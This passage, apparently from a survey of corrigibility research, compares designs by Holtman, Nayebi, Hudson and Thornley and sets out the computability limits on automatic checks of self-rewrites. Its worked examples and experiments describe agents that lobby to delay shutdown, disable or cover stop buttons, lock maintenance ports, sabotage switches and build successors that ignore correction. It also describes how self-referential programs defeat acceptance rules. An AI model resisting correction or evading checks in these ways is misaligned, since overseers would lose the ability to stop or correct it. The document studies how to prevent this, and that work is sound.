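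With these numbers, the AI would choose B over C if it gave a unit of staple value slightly more than a millionth of the weight of a unit of paperclip value. The weight would have to be larger for a smaller disaster, exceeding a tenth if C reduced staple value by only 10 units. But an agent that cares about its next goal may also care when it receives that goal, which would bring back the motive to influence the operators.

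### Holtman's safety layer

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020; first published 2019) presents a design meant to keep an agent indifferent to correction and to protect that indifference from rewrites. Holtman traces part of the successor failure to the 2015 model, which places the utility function outside the world, where nothing can alter it, so the agent has no reason to guard it. He puts the function inside the world, where the agent or anyone else can rewrite it. His agent is the "realistic" kind that Everitt and colleagues studied, which judges every future by its present goal.

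The agent collects a reward at each step. Before a press, it follows the normal reward function, and afterwards the shutdown one. At the step when the press registers, it also receives a correction,

f(x) = V_N(x) − V_S(x),

where x is the state of the world at that moment. V_N(x) is what an agent with the normal goal would go on to earn from there, by the normal measure. V_S(x) is what an agent with an intact shutdown goal would earn, by the shutdown measure. The agent calculates both from the same state, so it never has to suppose that a certain press didn't happen.

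This small change gives the agent a reason to protect its shutdown goal. Take the earlier values of 10 for the task and 1 for a proper shutdown, and suppose a rewrite would damage the shutdown goal so that the controller stops badly, which is worth only 0.2. The 2015 correction would rise to 9.8, keeping the total after a press at 10. Holtman's correction stays at 9 because it still subtracts the 1 that an intact goal would earn, so the total drops to 9.2. Holtman proved that the agent avoids such a rewrite if the button has any chance of being pressed and the rewrite changes nothing else.

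The controller might still choose a rewrite that brings some other benefit. With a 0.3 chance of a press, the expected loss here is 0.24, so the controller would accept the damage in return for any benefit worth more than that.

The correction doesn't protect separate machines either. A loading arm that doesn't respond to the button is part of the state x, so it lowers V_S(x). The correction then rises, and the agent is indifferent again. Holtman therefore adds a penalty of 10,000 at every step in which V_S falls below a threshold, which gives the agent a reason to keep the equipment it would need to carry out the shutdown goal.

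### The car factory

Holtman tested the layer in a simulated factory where an agent builds ten cars at each step. At first, a petrol car earns the agent 2 points and an electric car earns 1. People come to dislike petrol cars and press a button at the end of step 6, after which each petrol car loses the agent 2 points. The agent can build only nine cars in a step and use the remaining effort to lobby for an earlier or later press. It has an exact model of its small world and always finds the best plan.

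Without a correction, the agent lobbied to delay the press. If one lobbying action could delay it by two steps, the press never came. With Holtman's correction, the agent did no lobbying at any of the five strengths compared, and the press came after step 6 every time. The 2015 correction failed in this factory because the agent could foresee the press with certainty, which left the "no press" average undefined. Holtman's simulator used zero for that average, and the agent lobbied again.

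The agent with the penalty also gave up a car to save equipment that it would need after the press, and when it built a second assembly line, it chose one that could stop. Holtman also tested an agent without the penalty, reducing the correction to 90 per cent instead. That agent also built a line that could stop, but it lobbied a little. Armstrong's result suggests this trade-off, since an agent that cares somewhat about what happens after the press also cares about when the press comes.

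Some of the behaviour remained odd. In one run, the agent stopped production at step 6 to improve its petrol line, although it could foresee that the button would be pressed and never used the improvement. In another, the agent could build an arm that would press the button if the agent lost a gamble for twice the usual number of cars. The agent with the 2015 correction gambled even when its chance of winning was 30 per cent. Holtman's agent ignored the arm and considered only the odds, so it gambled when the chance was 60 per cent, but it had still arranged for its own button to be pressed.

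### How much Holtman proved

Holtman says the design meets all five corrigibility requirements proposed in 2015, and a sixth he added, about keeping shutdown equipment working. His claim is better supported for some of these requirements than for others.

| Requirement | Support |
|---|---|
| Shut down after a press | Proof |
| Do not prevent or cause a press | Engineering measures that make both costly, and a normal goal with no motive of its own to do either |
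| Keep the property through the agent's own rewrites | Proof of an incentive, which a large enough benefit can outweigh |
| Build only helpers that obey | Penalty for helpers that affect the shutdown score, informal argument for the rest |
| Otherwise pursue the normal goal | Proof, with an exception for the penalty |
| Keep shutdown equipment working | Penalty, in worlds that do not work against it |

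The engineering measures matter because a small incentive can lead an indifferent agent either to preserve the button or to disable it. In the simulation, an agent would disable the button if doing so let it build 1 per cent more cars. Holtman suggests making the agent depend on a steady stream of signed permissions from a control centre, and treating a break in the stream as a button press. The agent would then have to steal the key or break the encryption to disable the button.

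The informal argument is that a capable agent will want to be able to redirect its helpers, since its own plans may change. This is plausible for many helpers, but the operators need it to hold for all of them. For instance, a production line that makes only petrol engines escapes the penalty because the shutdown function counts finished cars.

Holtman's proofs also assume that the agent can always find a best action that leaves its reward function untouched. Two invented animals illustrate how this assumption can fail. The Unstoppable Weasel chews through the agent's wiring, and no design can survive it. The Bribal Cat offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes its correction. The agent refused four cars and accepted six. An extra penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function raised the bribe needed to about 5,000 cars. However, too large a penalty would make the agent devote a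 lot of resources to guarding against meteorites, or give in to anyone who threatened to tamper with it.

A further assumption is that the world reacts in the same way whichever reward function the agent has. While trying to remove this assumption, Holtman found a failure in which the agent could build a device that sabotages electric cars if it detects an agent with the pure shutdown goal. Such an agent exists only in the first agent's calculation of V_S, where the device lowers V_S and so raises the correction. An improved version of the layer removes this incentive and needs only the assumption about keeping the reward function. Holtman adds that his later work includes an agent that meets all six requirements and still lobbies for other reasons.

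### Doubts about the claim

Yudkowsky, a co-author of the 2015 paper, commented online that he had not yet looked at Holtman's paper but "would be very surprised if it fulfilled the claims made in the abstract". He was warning people to read it carefully and did not identify an error. Another researcher, Alex Turner, had read about six pages and objected that Holtman had proved a formal property which might match corrigible behaviour in some situations, while the abstract seemed to promise safe behaviour from arbitrarily advanced agents. He also asked how an AI would tell a person pressing the button from a rock falling on it.

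Holtman replied that any press of the button should stop the agent, even one by a rock, because he did not trust a machine to tell the difference in an emergency. He claimed to reduce the risk under stated conditions, not to eliminate it. His reply answers the objection about the rock, but Turner's complaint about the word "corrigible" still has some merit, because the agent in Holtman's later work lobbies even though it meets all six requirements.

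It is also unclear whether anyone could fit the layer to a trained system. In the discussion under Holtman's announcement of the paper, a researcher who studies how trained systems acquire goals pointed out that training may not produce the utility function the designers intended, and that if they add the layer afterwards, the system may be too opaque to modify or may learn to disable the layer. Holtman answered that the layer also gives the agent an incentive to preserve it, but he did not know whether anyone could add it to a neural network. Laurent Orseau and Armstrong had shown that repeated interruptions need not distort what some learning algorithms learn. *The Veto Variable* notes that this guarantee depends on the algorithm and holds only in the limit of long learning.

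Turner also had doubts about an AI that rebuilds its whole way of reasoning and may no longer represent the button as its designers did. Holtman's advice, barring a major breakthrough, was "don't build a system like that if you want to be safe".

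## Ranking obedience above the task, and other recent designs

An indifferent controller gains nothing by resisting the stop button, but it also will not give up any timber to keep the button working. One response is to make the agent value obedience in itself, above any amount of timber. Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, does this in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* by giving the agent five separate objectives in order of priority.

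### The off-switch game

Nayebi starts from a model that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. An assistant considering an action can bypass its off switch and act at once, switch itself off, or wait while a person either approves the action or switches the assistant off. The assistant's goal is to do whatever the person wants, but it is unsure what that is.

Suppose the saw's controller can start a night shift, switch itself off, or wait for the operator to decide. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that the shift would be worth 10 to her and a 40 per cent chance that it would be worth −10. Starting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the operator always decides correctly, waiting is worth 6, because the shift then goes ahead only when it benefits her. So the controller waits, and it accepts being switched off because her refusal shows that the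 shift was a bad idea.

This depends on the operator's judgement. If she decides wrongly 40 per cent of the time, waiting is worth only 2, and with a less reliable operator the controller does better to start at once. Later work found that giving the person more information, or the assistant less, can also make the assistant less willing to wait, because waiting gives the person information. *Corrigibility Transformation* raises the more basic objection that the game assumes an assistant that already tries to do what people want, and building one is an open problem.

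### Five objectives in order

Nayebi's agent waits because waiting earns it a high score, whatever it thinks of the operator. It maximises a weighted sum,

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅,

where each U is one of the objectives below. The weights in the last column are an example.

| Objective | What the saw's controller must do | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | Wait for approval, and neither act nor switch off without it | 1 or −1 | 60 |
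| Switch access | Leave the chance that the button works as it would have been anyway | 0 to −1 | 50 |
| Truthfulness | Send only true messages | 1 or −1 | 40 |
| Caution | Leave a range of other measures as they would have been if it had done nothing | 0 to −1 | 30 |
| Task | Cut planks | −1 to 1 | 1 |

To see how large the weights must be, consider only deference and the task, and suppose the task reward is between 0 and 1 at each of 10 steps. One act of disobedience might raise the total task reward from 0 to 10, so the penalty for it must be greater than 10. With a penalty of 9, the controller would disobey whenever doing so raised the total from 0 to 10.

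With five objectives, the cost of disobedience must exceed everything the agent could gain on the others by disobeying. If the task's score lies between −B and B, and c is the smallest penalty that the caution objective ever imposes, Nayebi's conditions are

- α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₄ > (2B/c)α₅

The weights in the table satisfy these conditions for B = 1 and c = 0.1. Acting without approval lowers the deference score from 1 to −1, which reduces the weighted total by 120. The controller could gain at most 80 from truthfulness, 30 from caution and 2 from the task, or 112 in all. Switch access is not included because waiting leaves the switch alone.

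Nayebi's Theorem 1 covers a single round of the game. An agent that maximises this total always waits for approval when it can, leaves the chance of a successful shutdown unchanged, sends only true messages, incurs no caution penalty, and does the task as well as these restrictions allow. This holds however badly the person decides and whatever either side knows. The result is less surprising than it sounds, because the designers made waiting the most valuable move. The theorem adds the arithmetic that keeps the objectives from undermining each other.

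An obedient agent can still do harm. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent, then shows that a corrigible agent does benefit people under two added assumptions. The first is that the operator switches the agent off whenever its proposed action would be worse than shutdown. The second is that shutting down at the start is not itself harmful on average.

The smallest penalty, c, is harder to arrange than it appears from the formula. Suppose a shortcut lowers the chance that the button works by 0.1 percentage points. The loss on switch access is only 50 × 0.001 = 0.05, while the task might gain as much as 2. The order of priority holds only if the shortcut also incurs a penalty of at least 0.1 on the caution objective, which is a weighted loss of at least 3.

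Nayebi suggests either rounding every caution penalty up to a fixed minimum or ignoring penalties below a threshold. If the designers round up, the penalty for a cut that disturbs any of the measures even slightly outweighs any reward from the task, so a controller whose every cut has some side effect will leave the motor off. If they use a threshold, small effects incur almost no penalty. Since the objective compares each step only with doing nothing at that step, many small shortcuts could together make the button completely unreliable.

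### Many steps and learned objectives

Theorem 3 extends the guarantee to T rounds, to agents that create other agents, and to objectives that the agent has learned imperfectly. It limits the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or incurs a caution penalty to at most

ε × C × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹).

Here ε combines the errors in the learned objectives and in planning, C shrinks as the margins between the weights grow, and γ is the discount factor. Discounting makes the sum in brackets grow quickly, and it also lets a slightly careless agent get exponentially worse as it rewrites itself.

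The theorem also assumes that every margin exceeds 2γ/(1−γ) times the sum of the weights, which can hold only if γ is very small. If the smallest margin is m, the conditions on the weights require α₂, α₃ and α₄ to be at least m and α₁ to be at least 2m, so the weights add up to more than 5m. The assumption then requires m to be greater than 10mγ/(1−γ), which is possible only if γ is below 1/11. With the weights in the table, γ must be below 0.003. A controller covered by the theorem therefore values a plank one step later at less than an eleventh of a plank now, which makes the controller almost useless for planning a day's work.

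Even at γ = 1/11, the sum in brackets reaches about 2.6 billion after ten steps, so the bound is informative only if the errors are around a billionth or smaller. The theorem's other two parts are no stronger. One concerns a meter that tracks, from 0 to 1, how much control people have lost. Over ten steps, it allows a 99 per cent chance that the meter passes 0.5. The other guarantees that people will be no worse off than if they had shut the agent down at the start, but only if the task score is at its maximum in every safe situation and the agent makes no errors. These are worst-case bounds, so a real agent might do far better.

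A more promising way to use the design is to have the agent judge each step separately. Nayebi regards the four safety objectives as tests of single steps, in which the right choice does not depend on forecasts. If the agent really did judge steps this way, the result for one round would apply to every step, and the chance of a failure over ten steps would be at most ten times the chance of a failure in one.

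### Who measures deference and truth?

For a single round with errors, Nayebi's bound on the chance of failure is C(p + 4e), where p is the planning error and e is the largest error in the weighted total. The example weights give a C of about 1.15. They also multiply any error in measuring deference by 60. To keep the bound below 1 per cent, the controller would have to measure deference to within about 0.00004 on a scale from −1 to 1, even with no other errors. Multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't help, because it multiplies the errors as well.

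Somebody has to supply measures that good. In the theorem, messages belong to a small formal language with a definite rule for when each sentence is true. An agent that talks to people would instead need a way to judge ordinary speech. The extended version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* acknowledges this gap and fairly describes it as the usual machine-learning problem of gathering enough data and evaluating the results well. For truthfulness and deference, however, that is most of the problem.

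True statements can also mislead. Suppose the controller runs its loudest cuts after lunch and reports that noise stayed within the limit all morning. Nayebi relies on the caution objective to prevent misleading but true statements that lead to something irreversible. The noise report only keeps the operators from asking for a quieter saw, and they could still ask tomorrow, so the objective may well not prevent it.

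Deference also has a practical drawback. The agent must get approval for each action, and an operator who has to approve every movement of a saw will soon approve them without looking. The assumption that she stops every harmful action is then false, even though the controller's behaviour has not changed.

### Successors that inherit by definition

Nayebi's multi-step theorem makes successors corrigible by definition, because the action that creates a new agent copies the five objectives into it. The theorem so covers a controller that installs a faster planner with the same objectives, but it doesn't show that a controller free to write any program would choose such a successor. If the new planner pursues the copied objectives less accurately, the old error bounds no longer apply. Nayebi also proves that if someone overwrites the objectives, no general procedure can decide whether the resulting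 agent will ever misbehave.

One of the measures under caution does give the agent a reason to keep its objectives. The measure falls from 1 to 0 if anything changes the objectives or their weights, and the agent loses points if its own action makes such a change more likely than doing nothing would.

This protection hinders correction. If the operators load new objectives without the controller's help, the change would have happened anyway, so the controller incurs no penalty. But if the controller must first unlock its maintenance port, unlocking it makes the change more likely, so the controller has a reason not to propose it. The design handles shutdown better than the replacement of a mistaken goal.

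### Paying for the value of refusal

*Corrigibility Transformation*, an October 2025 paper by Rubi Hudson of the University of Toronto, concentrates on replacing goals. Its agent also judges one step at a time, but the score for each step includes a forecast of everything that follows. With every action, the agent also decides whether to accept any new goal or shutdown order that arrives through the proper channel, and it can freely refuse.

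1. Predict the total that the original goal would earn, over all future steps, if the agent took this action and refused all updates.
2. Pay the agent that amount immediately, whether it refuses or accepts.
3. Add a small bonus, δ, if it accepts.

In symbols, for an action a in situation s,

R(s, a, refuse) = Q(s, a, refuse) and R(s, a, accept) = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ,

where Q is the predicted total and the agent's new discount factor is 0. Suppose the operators are about to install the noise goal, which would cut the month's output from 1,000 planks to 700, and locking the maintenance port would cost 5 planks.

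| Choice | Planks expected | New score with δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep cutting, refuse updates | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Keep cutting, accept updates | 700 | 1,001 |
| Lock the port, refuse updates | 995 | 995 |
| Lock the port, accept updates | 995 | 996 |

A controller that valued only planks and could not refuse an update would lock the port. If it can refuse without penalty, locking the port only wastes 5 planks. The bonus then gives it a reason to accept the update rather than refuse, so it keeps cutting and accepts. It has no reason to provoke an update, because the bonus rewards willingness to accept one and does not depend on whether one arrives.

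Utility indifference also compensates an agent for the score it would have received without correction. Hudson's version gives the agent its score after it has chosen an action but before it carries the action out, so editing its goal or beliefs to make the future look better would come too late to raise that score.

Hudson also gives a formal definition of a corrigible goal. Let Best(s, P) be the set of best actions in situation s when P gives the probabilities of what happens next. Choose any set C of situations, and let P_C be the same as P except that in those situations a proper update leaves the goal unchanged. The goal is corrigible if, for every s and every C,

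Best(s, P) = Best(s, P_C).

In other words, the agent's best actions are the same whether or not updates take effect. Plank-counting fails this test because if updates take effect, the controller's best action is to refuse them or lock the port, but if they do nothing, it has no reason to do either.

Hudson proves that the transformation makes a goal corrigible as long as the goal places no value on preventing updates for its own sake. Until the first update signal arrives, the agent also performs as well on the original goal as an agent that pursues it directly. This second result assumes that the environment responds the same way to an agent whether it has the original or the transformed goal. Holtman's proofs make a similar assumption.

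The controller still has no reason to look after the port. It forecasts as if it will refuse all updates, which makes a working port worth nothing to it, so it will not give up even one plank to clear out sawdust. If the lock also kept out dust and saved 8 planks, the controller would lock the port for that reason alone. Hudson notes that designers must ensure the agent loses something by disrupting the channel, because the transformation only discourages interference that carries such a loss.

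The guarantee also applies only when the operator uses the proper channel. An operator who sees smoke and pulls the plug is not using that channel, and the original goal gives the controller good reason to guard its power cable. Designers can define the channel more broadly, but they have to anticipate cases like this one.

Accepting an update always scores δ more than refusing it, even if the forecast is wrong, because the same forecast applies to both. But a wrong forecast can make locking the port look better than cutting. Training adds another risk, because only the forecast for the action the agent takes can be checked against the outcome. A predictor could give false forecasts for the other actions to steer the agent towards one with easily predicted results. Hudson proposes making two predictors compete, with each gaining what the other loses.

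### Two gridworlds

Hudson tested the transformation with small neural networks that move around a grid. In one experiment, the agent earned a reward of 32 for reaching a goal square, but first had to cross two tiles, each with a 90 per cent chance of shutting it down. One tile represented a proper shutdown order and the other an improper one. The agent could disable either tile by pressing a button, and could also refuse the proper order without penalty. Hudson wanted it to disable only the improper tile.

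Hudson trained five versions of the agent, 64 times each. The table shows what they did when the improper tile was already off.

| Version | Accepted the proper shutdown | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 8% | 89% |
| Reward of 2 for accepting shutdown | 8% | 88% |
| Reward of 128 for accepting shutdown | 9% | 89% |
| No ability to refuse | 2% | 70% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 92% | 8% |

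The tile worked only 90 per cent of the time, and the transformed agents accepted orders in 89 per cent of runs with both tiles active, so they accepted practically every order they received. With the proper tile off, they always reached the goal. The agents that could not refuse pressed the button that disabled the proper tile in 80 per cent of runs, so being unable to refuse led them to sabotage the switch.

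The 128-point reward must have failed for a different reason, since it made accepting shutdown worth four times as much as reaching the goal. All the agents had first practised routes on which they refused shutdown, and they received this reward only when they accepted a shutdown order. The transformation gave its bonus on every step, so the agents had far more chances to learn from it. The experiment therefore shows that the transformed goal is easier to learn as well as better designed.

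In the other experiment, the agent collected fruit and earned a reward of 1 for each piece, ripe or unripe. Picking an unripe fruit under supervision had a 90 per cent chance of triggering an update that replaced the agent's policy with one that picked only ripe fruit. On grids where 60 per cent of the squares held fruit, the transformed agents accepted 98 per cent of updates, compared with 5 per cent for agents given standard training. Agents that could not refuse updates rarely picked supervised fruit, averaging 0.3 pieces compared with 7.8 for the standard agents. A reward of 64 for accepting updates produced a 96 per cent acceptance rate on these grids, almost matching the transformation, but it worked less well when fruit was scarcer.

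These are tiny worlds with a clearly marked channel. The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning version of *Corrigibility Transformation* adds tests on language models that write code, with the new goal supplied in the prompt. The models accepted shutdown and changes of goal, and still performed well when no update took effect. This is weaker evidence about what a model would do if it had learned the goal in training, because a goal supplied in a prompt is an instruction.

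### A veto over descendants

Hudson gives two reasons why a corrigible agent might build an incorrigible one. The corrigible version may take more resources to build, and it may be less useful because the operators could change its goal. The extended transformation deals with each reason separately.

To remove the advantage of creating an incorrigible agent, the design gives any action that does so a penalty larger than anything the original goal could gain from it. To address the worry about updates, the design extends the right of refusal to every agent the first one creates, and to every agent those create in turn. An update to any of them then needs the approval of that agent and all its predecessors. The first agent's score is what it predicts its helper would achieve if every update were vetoed. It also gets the bonus for not using the veto.

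Suppose the month's output would be 1,000 planks with no loading arm, 1,030 with an arm that obeys the operators, and 1,040 with an arm that ignores them. With a penalty of 50, the disobedient arm scores 990. The controller builds the obedient one, even if it expects the operators to slow the arm down next week. Without the veto, that expectation could have made the obedient arm look worse than no arm.

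Hudson proves that this makes corrigibility pass from agent to agent, but calls the model "more stylized" because it assumes a complete list of the actions that create incorrigible agents. A timer relay that keeps the motor powered after a stop order might not be on the list. The agent also has a reason to look for such omissions, because using one to avoid the penalty can gain it nearly the full amount of the penalty.

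The veto raises problems for a program that overwrites itself. By the thousandth version, the 999 earlier ones no longer exist, so the designers must decide who exercises the veto on their behalf. If the earlier versions are kept, a single faulty one could block corrections to every later version.

### No preference about how long to run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is one way a run could go from start to shutdown. The agent prefers 1,000 planks in a full day to 900 in a full day, but has no preference between 1,000 in a full day and 500 in a half day.

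Having no preference differs from being indifferent. An indifferent controller would prefer the half day to the full day if the half day yielded one more plank, whereas a controller with no preference would still have none. The designers therefore don't need to find a value for shutdown that exactly balances the value of carrying on, as they would if the controller could trade one off against the other.

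According to Hudson's summary of the proposal, the agent decides as if it could not affect how long it will run. For example, a controller might give equal weight to being stopped at noon and to running until evening, and keep those weights whatever it does.

| Option | Planks if stopped at noon | Planks if it runs until evening | Value at fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 500 | 1,000 | 750 |
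| Lock a cover over the button | 495 | 995 | 745 |
| Fit a quieter blade | 0 | 1,050 | 525 |
| Fit a filter that passes presses only on exceptional mornings | 700 | 995 | 847.5 |

The controller leaves the button uncovered because the cover takes 5 planks whether the run is short or long, and the controller gives no weight to the longer run the cover would bring. Thornley's design is meant to produce this behavior. The other two rows illustrate Hudson's objection that outcomes in very unlikely cases can determine what the agent does.

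With the quieter blade, the operators wouldn't complain about noise. They would stop the saw at noon perhaps one day in a thousand, when the blade had shattered before cutting anything. The blade would yield about 1,049 planks a day on average, but the controller rejects it because it gives the day of the shattered blade half of the total weight. Thorstad worries about this kind of loss.

The filter makes the controller incorrigible because it lets a button press through only after a morning with 700 planks. Such mornings are rare, so in practice the operators can no longer stop the saw. The controller registers only that the mornings on which it stops are unusually good. An indifferent agent that arranges for its button to be pressed after bad luck makes a similar mistake.

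How such an agent treats successors depends on how designers define the length of a run. Suppose the run ends when the first program stops, but planks cut afterwards still count. The controller will then build a loading arm that keeps working after the stop, because the arm adds planks whatever the run's length. Designers can avoid this by counting the run as over only when every machine the controller has built has stopped, but they must then define "built".

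With that definition, the controller has some reason to prefer a successor that shares its pattern of preferences. An ordinary plank-counter would spend 5 planks covering the button, which makes it a worse successor whatever the length of the run. But this reason applies only when resisting shutdown uses up planks. If leaving out the stop handler saved a tenth of a plank, the controller would leave it out, since it ignores the longer run that would result. Thornley's pattern by itself therefore doesn't meet the successor requirement, for much the same reason that utility indifference doesn't.

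### Three sources of obedient successors

| Design | Why successors would accept correction | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nayebi's ordered objectives | Creating an agent copies the objectives into it | The agent builds a device that does not count as an agent, or a successor that pursues the objectives less accurately |
| Hudson's transformation | A penalty makes incorrigible agents unprofitable, and a veto removes the fear of updates | An action is missing from the list, or a faulty ancestor uses its veto |
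| Thornley's same-length preferences | A successor that spends effort on resisting is worse at every length | Leaving out the stop handler is cheaper |

Hudson's design comes closest to meeting the requirement, because it gives the agent a reason to choose an obedient successor when it could build a disobedient one. Nayebi's theorem excludes that choice, and the preferences Thornley proposes influence it only when resistance would disadvantage the agent.

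An acceptance rule could supply part of what is missing. If the objectives are coded in their own module, the controller can prove that a rewrite leaves the module unchanged by comparing two files, without trusting the successor's future proofs. It is much harder to prove that the new planner will pursue those objectives as accurately as the old one did, and Nayebi's bounds allow little inaccuracy when an objective is heavily weighted.

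### An assessment from September 2026

Max Harms, who runs a fund for corrigibility research, announced awards on 30 September 2026. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (2026), Harms writes that none of the past year's publications was a huge leap in understanding corrigibility, but calls Hudson's transformation "perhaps the most clear advance". The fund had awarded $75,000 to about two dozen researchers since July, including $14,000 to Hudson.

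Harms's rival approach is to make corrigibility an agent's only goal. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes this goal as empowering designated people to guide, correct and control the agent. Unlike Hudson's agent, such an agent would have a reason to clear sawdust from its own stop button. Harms nonetheless singled out for praise a design that starts from an arbitrary goal and makes it accept updates, rather than a version of Harms's own idea.

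Harms's approach has had even less testing. According to Wilbin's notes on an October 2025 interview with Harms, essentially no empirical work, such as benchmarks, training runs or papers, had followed the proposal. *Agents Gone ROGUE*, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, now measures whether AI agents stay open to correction during ordinary computer work. In each scenario, finishing the task conflicts with accepting correction, which is the problem all these designs are supposed to solve.

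## What an automatic check of rewrites can and cannot decide

All the designs so far need an acceptance rule that rejects rewrites that would remove their safeguards. Löb's theorem limits what a rule based on proofs can establish about successors that act on their own proofs. Computability theory also shows that no automatic rule that always gives an answer can judge every possible program correctly, whether it uses proofs, tests or a trained judge. Whether this matters in practice depends on whether a designer needs to judge every possible program.

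### Rice's theorem and Kleene's recursion theorem

Some questions about a program concern its text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines, and a checker can answer them by reading it. Others concern what the program does, such as whether a motor always stops after a button press. In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no algorithm can answer a question about what programs do correctly for every program, unless the answer is the same for all of them. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies this result to AI. Safety depends on what a system does, so no algorithm can correctly sort all programs into safe and unsafe ones.

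The reason is the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish. For any program P, we can write a controller that runs P in the background and responds to the stop button only until P finishes. This controller is safe exactly when P never finishes, so a perfect safety checker would solve the halting problem. Checking one particular program may still be easy, as it was for the saw's first controller.

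Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem shows that a program can use its own complete text. Let φₑ be the function that program e computes, and let f be any computable way of turning one program into another. Then there is a program e for which

φₑ = φ_f(e),

so e behaves exactly like its transformed version. If f(e) is "run the acceptance rule on the text e", the theorem supplies a program that runs the acceptance rule on itself. Zhang and colleagues describe the construction as a working part plus a description from which the program can rebuild the whole, an arrangement that John von Neumann also used for self-reproducing machines.

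### Good if rejected, bad if accepted

Moser and colleagues use Kleene's theorem to show what goes wrong when an acceptance rule has to be right about everything. In their model, p is the current program, q is a proposed replacement, and J is a score that measures how good a program really is. Nobody needs to be able to calculate J. The rule V(p, q) always finishes, and returns 1 to accept q or 0 to reject it. It can have two desirable properties:

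- It is sound if it accepts q only when J(q) > J(p).
- It is complete if it accepts q whenever J(q) > J(p).

Here, a rule is sound if it never accepts a bad rewrite and complete if it accepts every improvement. A theory is sound if it proves only true statements.

By Theorem 1, no rule has both properties, even for a very simple score. Let J be 1 if a program finishes on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so J(p) = 0. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program q that calculates V(p, q), then outputs 0 if the result is 1 and 1 if the result is 0.

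- If the rule accepts q, then q outputs 0. It is no better than p, so the rule is not sound.
- If the rule rejects q, then q outputs 1. It is better than p, so the rule is not complete.

The proof works for almost any score. It requires only that the score depends on the program's behaviour, not its text, and that some program scores higher than another. A candidate program for the saw could run the acceptance rule on itself, then leave the motor idle if accepted and cut 1,040 planks if rejected.

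Moser and colleagues acknowledge that, for a fixed p, this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Their proof also shows how to build the program that defeats a given rule. This matters because a proposer that has learned to predict the rule might find such a program while looking for ways to get its rewrites accepted.

A designer might instead require the rule only to choose one improvement from a list, without judging every candidate. The rule may read the code that generates the list. It must never return a program that is not an improvement, and it must return something if the list contains an improvement. Theorem 2 shows that no rule can do this for every list either. The proof uses a list whose first entry is a new program q and whose other entries are all p. When q runs, it computes the rule's choice and outputs 0 if that choice is q and 1 otherwise. If the rule chooses q, then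 q is not an improvement. If it does not, then q is the only improvement on the list, and the rule has failed to return it.

Random choices do not help. Suppose a rule tosses coins, always finishes, and gives the wrong answer at most a third of the time. For any pair of programs, there are only finitely many possible sequences of tosses, so an ordinary program could go through them all, calculate the exact chance of acceptance, and accept if it is at least a half. That program would be a sound and complete rule without randomness, which Theorem 1 excludes.

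Keeping the rule's code secret makes the bad candidate harder to build, but the candidate still exists, and a proposer can learn about the rule from its past decisions. The model includes only computable procedures, so the theorems do not cover a rule that consults a person. Human review might therefore do better, but the theorems do not show that it would.

### Fixing the limits in advance

Both guarantees become possible if the rule works within set limits. In Theorem 3, the rule counts only what a program achieves within T steps, considers only B candidates, and limits the time for generating each one. It can then run every candidate and return the first whose score within T steps is higher than that of p.

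The self-referential candidate now runs out of time and scores 0. It would have to run the whole search inside itself, but the search takes more than T steps because it simulates up to T steps for each candidate. Moser and colleagues have formalised Theorems 1 to 3 in Lean.

They also extend Theorem 3 to agents that interact with their surroundings, provided the numbers of steps, actions and observations are finite, computing time per step is capped, and the probabilities and rewards are computable fractions. The computation required grows quickly with the number of steps. If the only observation is whether the button is up or down, 30 steps already allow 2³⁰ (about a billion) different records of presses.

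The limited score can also rise while the true score falls. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which this happens every time, and the table below shows the chain for ten tasks. The rule counts only the tasks that a program solves within the time limit, whereas the true score also counts those it solves later.

| Updates so far | Solved in time | Solved late | Not solved | Measured score | True score |
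|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update speeds up one slow solution and gives up another. The chain involves no self-reference or adversary, and a rule that is sound and complete for the measured score accepts every update. A test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend running one occasionally. They leave open how fast the true score can fall if the proposer adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

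### Agents that somebody has tampered with

The same limit applies to corrigibility. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that no procedure can always decide whether an agent with overwritten objectives will ever violate corrigibility. Nayebi's proof uses an agent much like the controller that runs P in its spare time. The agent does something catastrophic if an arbitrary program finishes, and otherwise stays idle.

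He extends the result to checkers that can use an oversight scheme such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. The extension assumes that the agent can use the same scheme, so it does not show that a more powerful checker must fail on agents that lack its resources.

Nayebi then restricts the question to an agent's first H steps. He argues that a randomised test can answer this narrower question quickly and without disclosing the agent's code or its users' records. The test runs the agent many times, adds random noise to protect privacy, and returns "safe" if the estimated rate of violations is below a quarter.

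However, his definition of safety requires the probability of a violation to be zero. With enough runs, an agent that ignores the button 10 per cent of the time would almost certainly pass. A stricter threshold would catch that agent. But sampling would still miss an agent that tosses 40 coins and ignores the button only if they all land heads, which happens about once in a trillion runs. An exhaustive check would find it, but each additional coin doubles the number of cases.

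A check of H steps also cannot detect an agent that starts to misbehave at step H+1. This matters less for a machine whose operators regularly restore it from a trusted copy. If they reset the saw every night, and nothing the controller does can survive the reset, a check that covers one day is enough.

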